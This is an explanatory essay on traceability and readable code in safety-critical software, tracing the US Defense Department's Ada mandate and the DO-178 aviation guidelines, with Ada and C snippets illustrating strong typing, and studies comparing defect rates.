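# Required traceability and readable code in safety-critical software: the Ada mandate, DO-178 and what they suggest for AI

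## What it means to trace software, and who can require it

Software traceability means recording which requirement each part of a program answers and which test checked it. Engineers rely on it, together with readable code, to let outsiders check software that could kill people if it failed. Two well-known rules have tried to bring about such checking. The US Department of Defense commissioned the programming language Ada in the 1970s, standardised it in 1983 and phased in a requirement for contractors to use it over the next few years. The Department dropped the requirement in 1997. Civil aviation has followed the DO-178 guidelines since 1982, and these now lead developers to link every line of critical flight software to a stated requirement and a test. Machine learning has again raised the question of how outsiders can check software, because nobody writes the program's behaviour line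 by line, and it is less clear what a reader would read or what a link would point to.

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language that a trained person can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the machine instructions that the processor carries out. Hardly anyone reads object code, so people who check software by reading it read the source, and then have to trust or test the translation.

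A requirement is a statement of what the software must do, such as "show the cabin temperature in degrees Fahrenheit". Verification is checking that the software does what its requirements state, by reading it, analysing it or running tests. Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz (2023), in *Why don't we trace?*, call a system safety-critical when its failure may harm people or the environment. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts losing a function, doing the wrong thing and doing something nobody intended as failures, and considers the last two often more serious than the first. That makes sense for aircraft, because pilots can usually fly on without an autopilot, but one that pushes the nose down by itself can endanger the flight.

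### Readable notation and linked records

Software is legible when a competent person who did not build it can read, follow and check it. Developers can work towards this in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One way to make software easier to trace is to write it in a notation that other people can read and a machine can check. Ada's designers stated this aim in *Design Goals and Sources*, a section of the language's 1983 reference manual, where they describe favouring "program readability over ease of writing". An Ada programmer has to declare every variable and its type, meaning the kind of value it may hold. The type never changes, so the compiler can check each operation against it before the program runs. If a program declares heights and temperatures as separate types, the compiler rejects any line that adds one to the other. The designers also chose English-like words over coded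 abbreviations. Because different teams increasingly wrote different parts of a program, the designers had the compiler check how separately compiled parts fit together as strictly as it checks the code inside each part.

Ada's designers wanted a small language and efficient programs as well as readable code, and they rejected any feature that needed excessive machine resources. Still, they accepted that programmers would have to put more effort into writing code to make it easier for others to read later.

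The other way is to keep records. In software, traceability means recorded links that let a reader go from a requirement to the code and tests that answer it, and back. *Benefits of Traceability in Software Development* (Arkley, 2007) places the origin of the term in US military work on electro-mechanical systems in the 1950s, when it meant roughly the ability to show that a system satisfied its requirements. The definition in *Model Traceability* (2006) also includes the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing", which matters a good deal for safety. A complete set of links therefore accounts for everything the programmers put in as well as everything the customer asked for.

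Two lines of Ada, invented for the purpose, show how far readable notation and linked records can come apart:

```
if Altitude < 500 then Mute_Alarm; end if;
X := (A * 9 + 160) / 5;   -- requirement 42
```

Almost anyone can read the upper line: if the altitude is below 500, mute the alarm. Suppose a programmer tired of the noise added it during a test and forgot to remove it. The compiler accepts the line because muting an alarm is a legal operation. A careful reviewer might find it odd, but can't tell from the line alone whether a requirement calls for it, and would have to search the requirements to learn that none does.

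The lower line links to its requirement through the text after the two hyphens. That text is a comment, a note for human readers that the compiler ignores, and it points to requirement 42, which covers cabin temperature. The arithmetic is also correct (20 degrees Celsius gives 68 Fahrenheit), but the line is hard to read. The reader has to work out that A is the temperature in Celsius, that X is the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and that 160 is 32 times 5, placed inside the division. The line is still legal Ada, because the language's designers could make unclear code harder to write but could not stop a programmer from naming a variable X.

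Engineers keep such links in comments, or in a table known as a trace matrix; NASA mentions both in its software engineering handbook. A matrix for the two lines, with one more requirement added, might look like this:

| Requirement | Design element | Source code | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42: show cabin temperature in Fahrenheit | Convert the Celsius reading | Lower line | Enter 20, expect 68 |
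| none | none | Upper line | none |
| 43: sound the alarm below 500 feet | Alarm logic | none | none |

The team fills in the columns from left to right as the work goes on. A checker can read right from requirement 43 to find that nobody has written its code, or left from the upper line of code to find that it traces to no requirement. NASA values the practice because it reveals both missing functions and source code with no parent in the design.

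Stray code can be dangerous even when it looks harmless. Rushby notes that apparently unreachable code has sometimes turned out to be reachable in circumstances the requirements did not foresee. It may then do something nobody intended. Reading such code more carefully does not help much if its writer and reader both mistakenly believe that it never runs.

A machine can also do more of the checking for readable notation than for linked records. The compiler applies Ada's typing rules to every line. A simple program can confirm that every line carries a requirement number, but only someone who understands both the line and the requirement can judge whether the line meets it. Arkley found aerospace projects that had tried to spare developers the work of recording links by giving it to a separate team, usually one responsible for quality control. These teams recorded links inaccurately and fell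 behind their projects.

Neither method protects against a bad requirement. Rushby distinguishes correct software, which does what its requirements state, from perfect software, which does what they should have stated. In his example, an aircraft's software may pump fuel from tank to tank exactly as its requirements specify, yet fail to keep the engines supplied or the aircraft balanced. He also holds that most software errors come from incorrect requirements, which would limit the value of any rule that relies on links to requirements.

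### Why a seller might not trace unasked

Arguably, sellers will not supply traceability unless someone makes them. A buyer can watch a program run but cannot see from the outside whether anyone kept honest links behind it, so the links do little to win the sale. They become useful years later, when someone has to change the program and needs to know which parts and tests the change will affect. That person may well work for the customer or another firm. Even within one company, the people who record the links may not benefit from them. *Overcoming the Traceability Benefit Problem* (Arkley and Riddle, 2005) attributes poor records to developers seeing no benefit in keeping them. Arkley's evidence came from interviews in 2002 with nineteen engineers on nine projects at BAE Systems, the British arms and aerospace company. The developers were best able to record the links but got nothing out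 of it, so they gave it low priority and the links ended up incomplete or out of date. Two decades later, a developer told Ruiz and colleagues that his or her firm's clients had never heard of traceability and "will never pay for it".

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and some evidence counts against it. Ruiz and colleagues surveyed 55 practitioners. Four in five of those who answered the question saw cost as the main obstacle to better tracing, yet only 37% thought the costs outweighed the benefits. Among the 47 who did trace, 57% gave the expected benefit as a reason and 49% gave a mandate. The sample was small, mostly European, and drawn from people with an opinion or some experience of the subject, so it probably makes tracing look better than it is. *Tailoring Traceability Information to Business Needs* (Arkley, Riddle and Brookes, 2006) describes a company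 whose profitability rose when it used traceability.

Arkley's thesis suggests when that happens. In one of its nine projects, a small team made sensors for cars, with all the specialists working together. They used their traceability links to reuse software from one product to the next, and to show the customer what a requested change would involve before agreeing to it. The people who recorded the links also benefited from them, which was mostly not the case on the large projects, where one team handed work to another.

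### A means of compliance and a condition of purchase

If sellers won't trace their software voluntarily, someone with power over the sale can require it, and a regulator's power differs from a customer's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approves the designs of airliners but does not buy them, and it considers software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. According to Rushby, the FAA first consults the manufacturer and settles the certification basis, which is the list of regulations that apply to the aircraft plus any special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, which is a way of showing that the aircraft meets those requirements. The regulations specify outcomes and do not mention trace matrices. For instance, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable".

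DO-178 offers one way to show that software meets the regulations. It is published not by the FAA but by RTCA, a US body that brings together manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties to draft technical guidance. EUROCAE publishes the European equivalent. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular for manufacturers, accepts DO-178C, the current issue, as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, and states that the circular itself is neither mandatory nor a regulation. However, a developer who takes this route must follow it in all applicable respects, which means meeting every objective for the software's level and showing the FAA the evidence on request. The level depends on how bad the worst effect of a fault would be.

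DO-178 is legally optional, but it comes close to being mandatory for a firm with an aircraft to certify. FAA's *AC 20-171* (2011) explains how manufacturers can propose a replacement for all or part of DO-178B, the previous issue. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) gives European manufacturers the same option if the alternative provides an equivalent level of software safety and the regulator approves it. Yet Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes compliance with DO-178B as the primary route to approval for about two decades. Rushby gives one reason why so few manufacturers would choose another route. To replace an objective with a different method, they have to show that the method satisfies the objective's intent, which is hard because the guidelines never state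 the intent of most objectives.

The Defense Department needed none of this machinery, because it was the customer. It made Ada a term of purchase, and a contractor who wanted to use another language could apply for a waiver or find another buyer. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), which the Department drew on when it reviewed its policy, dates the general requirement for new software to 1987 and describes it partly as a way to get the Department's own programmes to adopt modern engineering habits. A purchase condition is simpler to impose than a means of compliance, and the Department could drop it without asking anyone, but it has a narrower reach. Every manufacturer who wants to sell airliners in the United States needs the FAA's approval, whoever the customer is, whereas the Ada rule covered only the Department's own software.

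The two institutions also required different things. Under DO-178, a developer must show results but may choose the programming language and most of the methods. The Ada rule specified the method, so a contractor needed permission to use another language even if the resulting program was equally safe.

Unlike the buyers in the argument about sellers, the Department of Defense maintained much of its software itself, for a long time. By 1997 it had more than 50 million lines of Ada running in its weapons systems. The Department often benefited when a program was easy for people who hadn't written it to read, so it had reason to pay for readable code at the start. It also had a more immediate problem than illegible code, which was that its systems of the 1970s used some 450 programming languages, by the National Research Council's estimate.

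## 1968 to 1987: one language for weapons software

The figure of 450 languages goes back to *A Common Programming Language for the Department of Defense* (1976), by David Fisher of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that worked for the Department under contract. Fisher wrote that the Department used "at least 450" general-purpose languages and dialects, and that nobody knew whether the real number was 500 or 1500. Two decades later, the National Research Council still had only this estimate to cite, because the Department had never made a thorough count. The figure includes dialects, so two contractors who each altered FORTRAN would add two to the total. The argument for a common language doesn't depend much on the exact number, since even fifty languages would probably have been too many to supply with good compilers and trained staff.

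The Department's cost figure deserves more suspicion. The total cost of its computer systems rose 51 percent from 1968 to 1973, although hardware was getting much cheaper, and people at the time blamed software. Fisher offered less alarming explanations: the services were automating more tasks, expecting more of each program and paying their staff more. The 51 percent also covers only computers that the services reported under a 1965 law, the Brooks Bill. Fisher's rule of thumb was that computers inside weapons were the ones the services did not report under that law's general heading. So the best-known number in the case for a common weapons language seems to describe mostly office and laboratory machines.

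Fisher roughly estimated that the Department spent $3 billion to $3.5 billion on software in 1973, more than half of it on embedded computers, which are built into a larger system such as an aircraft, a ship or a missile. Their programs often had 50,000 lines or more and stayed in service for ten to fifteen years, while the people who maintained them changed. Fisher admitted that the Department largely did not know what its software cost, and that there was little evidence anyone could make it cheaper.

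### Locked in by a language

The stronger argument was about changing a weapon system after delivery. A contractor would often invent a language for one project, at the government's expense, that no other firm used. It usually wrote the compiler in yet another language, which it owned. When the Department wanted a change some years later, a rival firm would have had to learn the project's language and get hold of a compiler it had no right to, so the original developer kept the work. Fisher called such a language "a handy device to assure a continued flow of business". The source code might be clear to the firm that wrote it, but it was not usefully legible because no outsiders were competent to read it.

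Project managers had little reason to behave differently. Fisher explained that no existing language for embedded computers came with good, widely shared tools, so a project gained little by adopting one. It often needed a new compiler anyway, and inventing a new language cost little more. Each project then built its own primitive tools for finding errors and testing code. A manager who chose an older language to help the Department as a whole would have taken on extra risk and gained nothing. Arkley later found the same problem with traceability records.

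Fisher wrote that a common language would not by itself make software cheaper or more reliable. He said the little evidence available pointed to better programming methods, more sharing of software and better tools as the main sources of improvement. A common language would help by making those tools worth building. He expected total spending on software to rise if the effort succeeded, because the services would find more uses for software.

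The closest thing to an experiment in his paper was a project to write a program that could recognise hand-sent Morse code through noise. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the Department, asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to write it. The problem was new to them, but they could use software tools they had already built. By the usual rule of thumb, a programmer produced ten working instructions a day. The researchers produced between 139 and 909, depending on whether one counts data tables, supporting software and discarded code. Even the lowest figure is an impressive fourteen times the norm. However, this was a single project, and nobody solved the same problem in the ordinary way for comparison. The first version also ran at only a third to a half of the speed it needed, though the team fixed that in two weeks. The project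 tested good tools, so it had no direct bearing on whether everyone should use the same language.

### From Strawman to Green

In 1974 the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each set out to adopt a common language for its own use. In January 1975 the Director of Defense Research and Engineering asked them to work together, and the Department formed the High Order Language Working Group. A high-order language is designed for people to read, rather than to follow the machine's own instructions. Fisher became the group's technical adviser. According to *A Common Programming Language for the Department of Defense* (Brosgol, 2017), a mailing-list message about Fisher's work, he had already studied the Department's data-processing costs in a paper of October 1974.

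The group began with a deliberately vague and inconsistent set of requirements, which technical staff from the services drew up at a meeting in April 1975. The aim was to get future users to object and explain what they needed. Over nine months, more than 200 people from 85 Defense organisations, 26 contractors, 16 universities and 7 other bodies took part. Fisher reconciled their replies, sent out a new version and repeated the exercise. The result was a list of 78 characteristics, which each service approved in early 1976.

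The successive requirements documents were named Strawman, Woodenman, Tinman, Ironman and Steelman. The last, Steelman, was published as the Department of Defense's *Requirements for High Order Computer Programming Languages* (1978). Brosgol, who led one of the teams that later competed to design the language, describes Fisher as the documents' principal author.

Meanwhile the Department needed a rule for projects that could not wait. A directive of April 1976 required new defence systems to use an approved high-order language unless the developer could show that something else was more cost-effective. The first approved list, issued that November, contained COBOL and FORTRAN, already widely used in business and science, and the military languages TACPOL, CMS-2, SPL/1 and two versions of JOVIAL. This was a big reduction from 450, at least on paper, but the services still had separate languages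 for their weapons.

Fisher had hoped to adopt an existing language, or at worst to modify one, but the Department's evaluators went through dozens and found none that met the requirements. The Working Group thought that a committee's compromises would make for bad engineering, so it held a competition instead of designing a language itself. *The Language*, a page on the Ada programmers' website Ada Home, counts almost 20 proposals. *Timeline of Ada*, by the Ada compiler vendor AdaCore, lists Intermetrics, CII Honeywell Bull, SofTech and SRI as the winners of contracts for the first phase, which began in August 1977. Their designs were code-named Red, Green, Blue and Yellow.

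The Department cut the four to two after seeing preliminary designs, and chose Green in 1979. Green's principal designer was Jean Ichbiah, who worked with a team near Paris. The Department named the language after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician often described as the first programmer, and released it in 1980. Outsiders sent hundreds of comments, the language was revised, and it became an American national standard in 1983.

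### What an Ada compiler refuses

Ada's designers stated in their 1983 manual that they favored readers of code over writers, a preference already present in the customer's requirements. In 1976 Fisher had described a choice between ease of programming and safety from errors. A tolerant language lets programmers skip declarations, use short cryptic names and combine any kind of data with any other. That makes a program easy to write and, in his words, "very easy to abuse". He argued for safety because writing the code took less than a sixth of the total effort of programming, so spending somewhat longer on it could save much more time on testing and maintenance. He had no measurements of the size of the saving.

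Some programmers objected that clear programs run slowly. Fisher agreed that speed came first in some weapons whose computers could not be changed, and he wanted the language to allow for such cases. Elsewhere he put correctness first, arguing that a program that need not work correctly could be produced at no cost.

Steelman turned these preferences into rules. Programmers had to state their decisions explicitly, and neither they nor the compiler could abbreviate names. The compiler had to explain errors but could not try to correct them, presumably because a wrong correction would hide the mistake. Steelman also banned any restriction that a compiler could not enforce.

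Strong typing shows the difference this makes. Suppose an aircraft measures its height in feet, while another team has supplied the minimum safe height in metres. In Ada, a programmer might write:

```
type Feet   is new Float;
type Metres is new Float;
Height  : Feet   := 1000.0;
Minimum : Metres := 500.0;
...
if Height < Minimum then Sound_Alarm; end if;
```

Float is the ordinary type for numbers with a decimal point. The first two lines create two new types from it, and the compiler treats them as different kinds of thing even though the machine stores them in the same way. It rejects the last line, because it has no rule for comparing Feet with Metres. The equivalent in C, a language that many contractors preferred, looks almost the same:

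```
typedef float feet;
typedef float metres;
feet   height  = 1000.0;
metres minimum = 500.0;
...
if (height < minimum) sound_alarm();
```

A C compiler accepts this because `typedef` only gives an existing type another name, so feet and metres are both still plain numbers. The aircraft is at 1,000 feet, or about 305 metres, which is well below the 500-metre minimum. But the program compares 1000 with 500 and does not sound the alarm, because 1000 is not smaller.

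The Ada programmer has to deal with the error before the program will compile. The right correction is `Feet (Minimum * 3.2808)`, which turns 500 metres into about 1,640 feet, and the alarm then sounds. But a programmer in a hurry could write `Feet (Minimum)`, which the compiler also accepts, since Steelman banned automatic conversions between types and allowed explicit ones. This conversion relabels 500 metres as 500 feet, and the alarm is silent again. However, the conversion is now visible in the code, where a reviewer may ask about it.

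The protection also depends on the programmer declaring the two types. If both variables were of type Float, an Ada compiler would accept the comparison, as a C compiler does.

Range checks catch a different kind of mistake. Steelman required programs to state the range of every numeric variable. An Ada programmer can declare that a height lies between 0 and 60,000 feet, and if a faulty sensor then delivers 70,000, the program raises an exception. This signal interrupts normal work, and the programmer can write instructions for handling it, such as switching to another sensor. Ada also raises an exception if a program asks for the eleventh item in a list of ten, whereas C normally reads whatever happens to be next in memory. Because these checks happen while the program runs, they help protect the flight but don't warn anyone in advance. A reader can also see from the declared ranges what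 values the programmer expected, which in C would have to come from a comment or a guess.

Ada also lets programmers keep a component's specification apart from its body. The specification lists what the component offers to the rest of the program:

```
package Altimeter is
   function Height return Feet;
end Altimeter;
```

The body contains the instructions for reading the sensor, and another team can write it months later. In the meantime, the compiler can check every use of `Height` against the specification. The National Research Council lists this early checking of how parts fit together as one of the ways Ada supported good engineering, because teams could find mismatches before they had written most of the code. Separating the specification from the body also helps people understand a large system, because they can read the specifications first and open only the bodies that matter.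 But these three lines don't show whether the height is above the ground or above sea level, so the reader still needs a comment or a requirement for that.

### Why the compilers had to pass a test

A contract that specifies a language achieves little if each firm that writes a compiler can decide what the language means. Fisher had seen this happen with existing languages, whose definitions were so vague and incomplete that each new compiler created another incompatible dialect. Without a check on compilers, the Department could have replaced hundreds of languages with nearly as many versions of Ada.

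Britain set a precedent in 1970, when its Ministry of Defence adopted a language called CORAL-66 for real-time systems and required every computer used in weapons to have a tested and approved compiler for it. Fisher credited the policy with giving the British forces a common language, and said commercial firms had widely accepted it too. Congress also worried about dialects. In the Authorization Act for 1983, which the Department of Defense quoted in an account of its plans for Ada, Congress urged the department to introduce Ada faster and to limit "service variations" as far as possible.

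The Department responded by validating compilers. Its Ada Joint Program Office, which managed the language, had them run through a standard suite of test programs. Some programs were correct, and the compiler had to translate them so that they ran as the standard required. Others contained deliberate errors, and the compiler had to reject them. The incorrect programs were needed because a compiler that accepted the comparison of feet and metres could still translate every correct program properly. Compilers that passed received a certificate, and only certified compilers were allowed for software that the government would receive or maintain.

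A certificate meant that a compiler had followed the standard on the programs in the test suite, but the compiler could still have faults, run slowly or produce inefficient code. This was a problem in the early years. The National Research Council says the first production compilers appeared several years after the language's release in 1980 and describes them as large, slow, unreliable and expensive. Rowley (1983), in *Ada Compiler Status and Assoc'd DoD Policy*, a message to an internet newsgroup, reported that the first "production-quality" compiler, from the firm ROLM, had passed validation in June 1983.

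### The policies of 1983 and 1987

On 10 June 1983, Richard DeLauer, the Under Secretary of Defense for research and engineering, announced that the Department of Defense would require Ada. The text he circulated, *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1983), applied to "mission-critical" software, broadly the kind that weapons and military operations depend on. Projects had to use Ada if they entered advanced development from January 1984, less than seven months after the announcement, or full-scale engineering from July 1984.

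One newsgroup reader, ded (1983), in *Ada in six months*, thought that officials had probably made the announcement just to see how people would react, and that the dates had little chance of holding. This was not far off. By the Department's own account, the requirement applied only "consistent with approved introduction plans", which left each service some room. The text was also inconsistent: one paragraph allowed any language on an approved list, and another stated that Ada "shall be the programming language". The document's status is also unclear. It declared the 1976 list of languages cancelled, yet *Second DoD Directive* (Castor, 1987), a message from the head of the Ada office, announced that a new directive was replacing that same list. That suggests the 1983 text never fully took effect as a directive, although the Department treated its requirement as policy.

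Many contracts still went to projects in other languages, partly because Ada's compilers and tools were not ready. The Department of Defense tried again in the spring of 1987, when Deputy Secretary William Taft signed two directives within four days. The first was *Use of Ada in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3405.2, 1987). The second, *Computer Programming Language Policy* (Directive 3405.1, 1987), was broader and reused the title of the 1983 text.

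| | 1983 policy | Directive 3405.2 | Directive 3405.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software covered | New mission-critical systems | Weapon systems, including their training, testing and research computers | All of the Department's software |
| Approved alternatives to Ada | CMS-2, JOVIAL, FORTRAN, ATLAS (for test equipment) and COBOL (for business uses) | None without a waiver | Outside weapons, intelligence and command systems: the 1983 languages plus SPL/1, Pascal and Minimal BASIC, if more cost-effective over the software's life |
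| Existing systems | Exempt if already committed to an approved language | Could keep their language until a major upgrade | Could keep an authorised language until a major upgrade |
| Off-the-shelf software | Exempt if nobody expected to modify it | Ada preferred but not required, if nobody would modify it for the Department | Exempt if the Department neither modified nor maintained it |

The National Research Council's list of the 1983 alternatives also includes TACPOL and SPL/1, which are missing from the text DeLauer circulated. C is not on any of the lists.

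Directive 3405.2 also required weapons developers to use an Ada-based notation for their designs, and encouraged them to choose one that an Ada compiler could process. The aim was a design that, like the code, a machine could check and another firm could take over. Neither directive called for developers to link lines of code to requirements.

Both directives defined a major upgrade as the redesign or addition of more than one-third of the software. For smaller changes, a system's owners could keep using the old language. This was sensible, because nobody wanted to translate a working missile program into Ada to fix a small fault. A year later, in *3405.1 question*, french (1988), a contractor's employee, asked the newsgroup what the third should be measured against. If a ship's system has 300,000 lines and its owners rewrite a 50,000-line radar program from scratch, they have replaced a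 sixth of the system but all of the radar program. Directive 3405.2 applied the test to "a specific system or subsystem", so the rewrite would seem to count as major under that directive. The definition in Directive 3405.1 didn't mention subsystems.

Fisher had estimated in his own paper that the yearly revisions to a typical embedded program were about as large as the original program. If that was even roughly right, many systems would change by more than a third within months through a series of small repairs. It would also have been hard to tell when maintenance had become an upgrade, and a project that wanted to keep its old language had an incentive not to check closely.

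A project that wanted to write new weapons software in a language other than Ada needed a waiver for each system or subsystem. Directive 3405.1 called for an analysis of the risks and the costs over the system's life, and Directive 3405.2 added the costs of future upgrades and of running support centres. Each service could grant its own waivers, though few projects asked for one.

Off-the-shelf software was exempt because the reasons for the rule applied less to it. If a commercial firm maintained a product and sold it to many customers, the Department did not need to read the source code and had less reason to worry about a language that only one supplier understood. Public-domain programs and software the Department already owned had no vendor to maintain them, so they needed a waiver if they were in the wrong language, even when nobody planned to change them. The waiver request had to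 cover who would maintain them and whether the source code was available. Subject to an analysis of costs, Directive 3405.1 also ranked off-the-shelf products and advanced software tools first, Ada second, and the other approved languages last.

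## 1987 to 1998: how the Ada rule was followed, judged and dropped

In the late 1980s a House subcommittee chairman, hearing of projects in trouble with Ada, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out how the Department of Defense was using the language. The Department had no complete list of its Ada projects. It named 123 in October 1987 and had found another 76 by the following March, when the auditors gave up on a full count and examined 100. According to GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989), 87 of these were still in planning or development. The auditors identified about $391 million spent on three organisations that promoted Ada or modern programming methods and on the services' own supporting projects. They could not find out what it cost to write programs in Ada, because projects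 did not record that separately. The Department had also not set up any project to measure whether Ada saved money over the long term, and GAO urged it to do so.

### The rule becomes law

Congress legislated before it had the data. Its committees already believed that Ada would save money, and that the savings were late because too many systems still used other languages. Feldman (1990) reported in a newsgroup post, *info on the legislative Ada mandate*, that President Bush signed the defence appropriations bill containing the Ada rule on 5 November 1990. Section 8092 of the act, Public Law 101-511, required that after 1 June 1991 "all Department of Defense software shall be written in the programming language Ada". The rule applied only "where cost effective", and an official designated by the Secretary of Defense could grant exemptions.

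The law changed less than its wording suggests. According to GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991), the Department responded with a memorandum telling the services that the law reinforced existing policy. The Army and the Air Force thought their rules already complied. The Navy had allowed any approved language for information systems, such as payroll and logistics programs, and now required Ada for them too.

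The rule required Ada only "where cost effective". The Air Force's guidance, posted to the newsgroup as *Air Force's Interpretation of Ada "Cost Effective Policy"*, presumed that Ada was cost-effective and called for a full life-cycle cost analysis only from projects that needed a waiver. If the rule had applied only after someone showed that Ada was cost-effective, most projects could have avoided it by skipping the analysis.

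The services also disagreed about when a project needed a waiver. The strictest policy required one for any code not written in Ada, while the loosest allowed up to roughly 15 percent without one. A contractor whose 200,000-line system included 20,000 lines of C would have needed a waiver from one service but not from another.

Congress repeated the provision in the appropriations act for fiscal 1993. *AFMC Position on Ada Law* (Garlington, 1996) contains a memo in which an Air Force lawyer advised that this version was permanent and would bind the Department until Congress repealed or revised it.

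### Thirty-one waivers

The best figures on compliance come from a 1994 survey of the Department's code, which the National Research Council used in its review. About 79 percent of mission-critical software was in third-generation languages (general-purpose languages such as Ada, C and FORTRAN). Of that code, 33 percent was in Ada, 37 percent in the other approved languages, 22 percent in C and 3 percent in C++, an extension of C. So Ada made up about a quarter of all mission-critical code, seven years after the directives and eleven years after the first policy.

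The survey counted code in service, much of it older than the rule and allowed to stay in its old language, so its figures don't measure compliance. The 22 percent for C is harder to excuse, because the Department never put C on its approved list. Some of it may have been legitimate, in products that commercial vendors maintained. Still, if projects had been following the rule, the services would have received regular requests to use C, and they had granted only 31 waivers for any language since 1992 (14 in the Navy, 14 in the Air Force and 3 in the Army). Since officials approved most requests, the Council concluded that only a small percentage of the projects without Ada had ever asked for a waiver.

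Managers avoided requesting waivers even though they would probably get them. A request had to go as high as the service's acquisition executive or an assistant secretary of defense. It was also handled separately from the reviews at which senior people approved the rest of the project, so a manager had to defend one technical choice on its own. Many of the Department's staff told the Council that waivers were hard to defend, and managers feared that asking for one would make them look bad.

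Ignoring the rule was safer. David Emery, replying to Harbaugh (1997), in *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)*, described a lieutenant colonel who knowingly disobeyed it. Several investigations identified the officer, but nothing happened to him. Emery added that whoever chooses the language has usually been promoted or retired by the time the system needs serious maintenance. This is one angry Ada supporter's story, but it fits the Council's findings, and it explains why an officer might worry little about the long-term costs the rule was meant to reduce.

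Other managers followed the rule when they should have asked for a waiver. The Council found projects that had passed over good commercial tools for building screens and menus because the tools did not generate Ada. It also described a project that consisted of a new flight program, a simulator based on existing C code, and test equipment that mixed old and new components. The policy encouraged the manager to write all three in Ada or seek a waiver for all three. Neither choice made sense, because Ada suited the flight program and the simulator already worked in C.

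The Council thought the officials who granted waivers had enough expertise to handle the few requests they received, but not the number that full compliance would have produced. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Department, had found in 1987 that the Department did not offer software specialists adequate careers, and budget cuts in the early 1990s seem to have sent many of them to industry. A waiver also depended on comparing the cost of two languages over a system's whole life, and the Department had hardly any of the data needed to do that properly.

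### Compilers that came last

Part of the resistance to Ada came from its compilers, which gradually improved but kept arriving late. A C compiler is much easier to write and sells more copies, so it was usually the first to appear for a new microprocessor, followed by C++ and often Ada last. A project that wanted a newly released processor might have to wait for an Ada compiler or find a reason not to use the language.

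Commercial products caused a similar delay. Other programs use a database or windowing system through its interface, a set of commands they can call. Vendors normally supplied an interface for C, and the Ada version often cost more and arrived months or years later. Contractors could write the missing Ada interface themselves, but then had to revise it whenever the vendor changed the product.

Compiler certificates may have made matters worse. Robert Eachus, another participant in Harbaugh's thread, complained that a project was worst off if its machine had an Ada compiler with a lapsed certificate. He said the rule barred the project from using that compiler, but officials were unlikely to grant a waiver because an Ada compiler existed. Robert Dewar, whose company sold Ada compilers, called this bogus and asked for a documented case, but nobody in the thread supplied one.

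These problems reinforced one another. Few people outside defence bought Ada tools, so the market stayed small, at about $200 million a year. A survey of more than 2,300 colleges with computing courses found only 285 that taught Ada. The Council's committee reviewed job advertisements in two large newspapers and found that fewer than 3 percent of the references to languages and tools were to Ada, against more than 23 percent each for C and C++. Programmers who expected to leave the defence industry had good reason to avoid Ada, whatever its merits.

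Ada had also begun to look old. *Ada and C++*, a business case comparing the two languages for the Department, mentions a view that C++ might suit some of its software better because it supported object-oriented programming, which bundles data with the operations on it. The Department spent about $29 million to $35 million on a revised language, Ada 95, which added such features. By 1996 the Council judged Ada compilers as good as those for other languages, and programmers could download one for free. But many organisations had tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in something else, and they saw no reason to look again. Xerox compared four languages for its embedded software and found Ada the best in features, implementation and cost, but it kept writing most of that software in C and C++.

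### Did Ada programs have fewer defects?

The Department had promoted Ada for more than a decade before anyone outside it reviewed the evidence thoroughly. The National Research Council then collected the available evidence. This included Zeigler's 1995 comparison of Ada and C, and a comparison of Ada and FORTRAN by NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory in programs for spaceflight calculations. It also included figures from two consultants, Reifer and Jones, who had large private collections of project data, and Boeing's description of its experience with the 777 airliner.

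| Study | Software compared | Defects per thousand lines | Cost per line | Data open to outsiders? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeigler | Compilers and tools; one project in Ada, one in C | Ada 0.10, C 0.68 | Ada $6.60, C $10.50 | Yes |
| NASA laboratory | Flight dynamics; 15 Ada projects out of 120 | Ada 2.1, FORTRAN 4.8 | Ada 40% below FORTRAN for the same functions | Yes |
| Reifer | Military information systems | Ada 3.0, C++ 4.0, C 6.0 | Ada $30, C++ $25, C $25 | No |
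| Reifer | Embedded weapon systems | Ada 0.3, C++ 0.6, C 0.8 | Ada $150, C $175 | No |
| Jones | Telecommunications | Per function point: Ada 0.17, C++ 0.14, C 0.29 | Per function point: Ada $1,760, C++ $1,180, C $2,966 | No |
| Boeing | Airborne systems on the 777 | No correlation with language | No figures | No |

The unit in the third column, the KSLOC (a thousand source lines of code), can mislead. If two programs do the same job and have ten defects each, but one has twice as many lines, the longer one has half the defect rate, although its users are no better off. Ada's designers deliberately made the language wordy, so its defect rate might look good for this reason alone.

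Zeigler tried to correct for this by counting how many lines each language needed per feature of the product. He found 109 for Ada and 94 for C, which makes Ada about 16 percent wordier. Multiplying the lines per feature by the defects or the cost per line gives a fairer comparison:

| | Ada | C | C divided by Ada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects per thousand lines | 0.10 | 0.68 | 6.8 |
| Lines per feature | 109 | 94 | |
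| Defects per feature | 0.0109 | 0.0639 | 5.9 |
| Cost per line | $6.60 | $10.50 | 1.6 |
| Cost per feature | $719 | $987 | 1.37 |

So Ada keeps most of its advantage after the correction. Zeigler also checked whether the C code was more complex, whether weaker programmers worked on it, and whether the order in which people learned the languages mattered. The Council thought he made a good case that none of these biased the result. The comparison covered more than a million lines in each language, but all of the code came from one kind of product and from stable teams of experienced, highly capable programmers. It shows that Ada can do much better than C, but not that an ordinary contractor writing radar software would see a similar gap.

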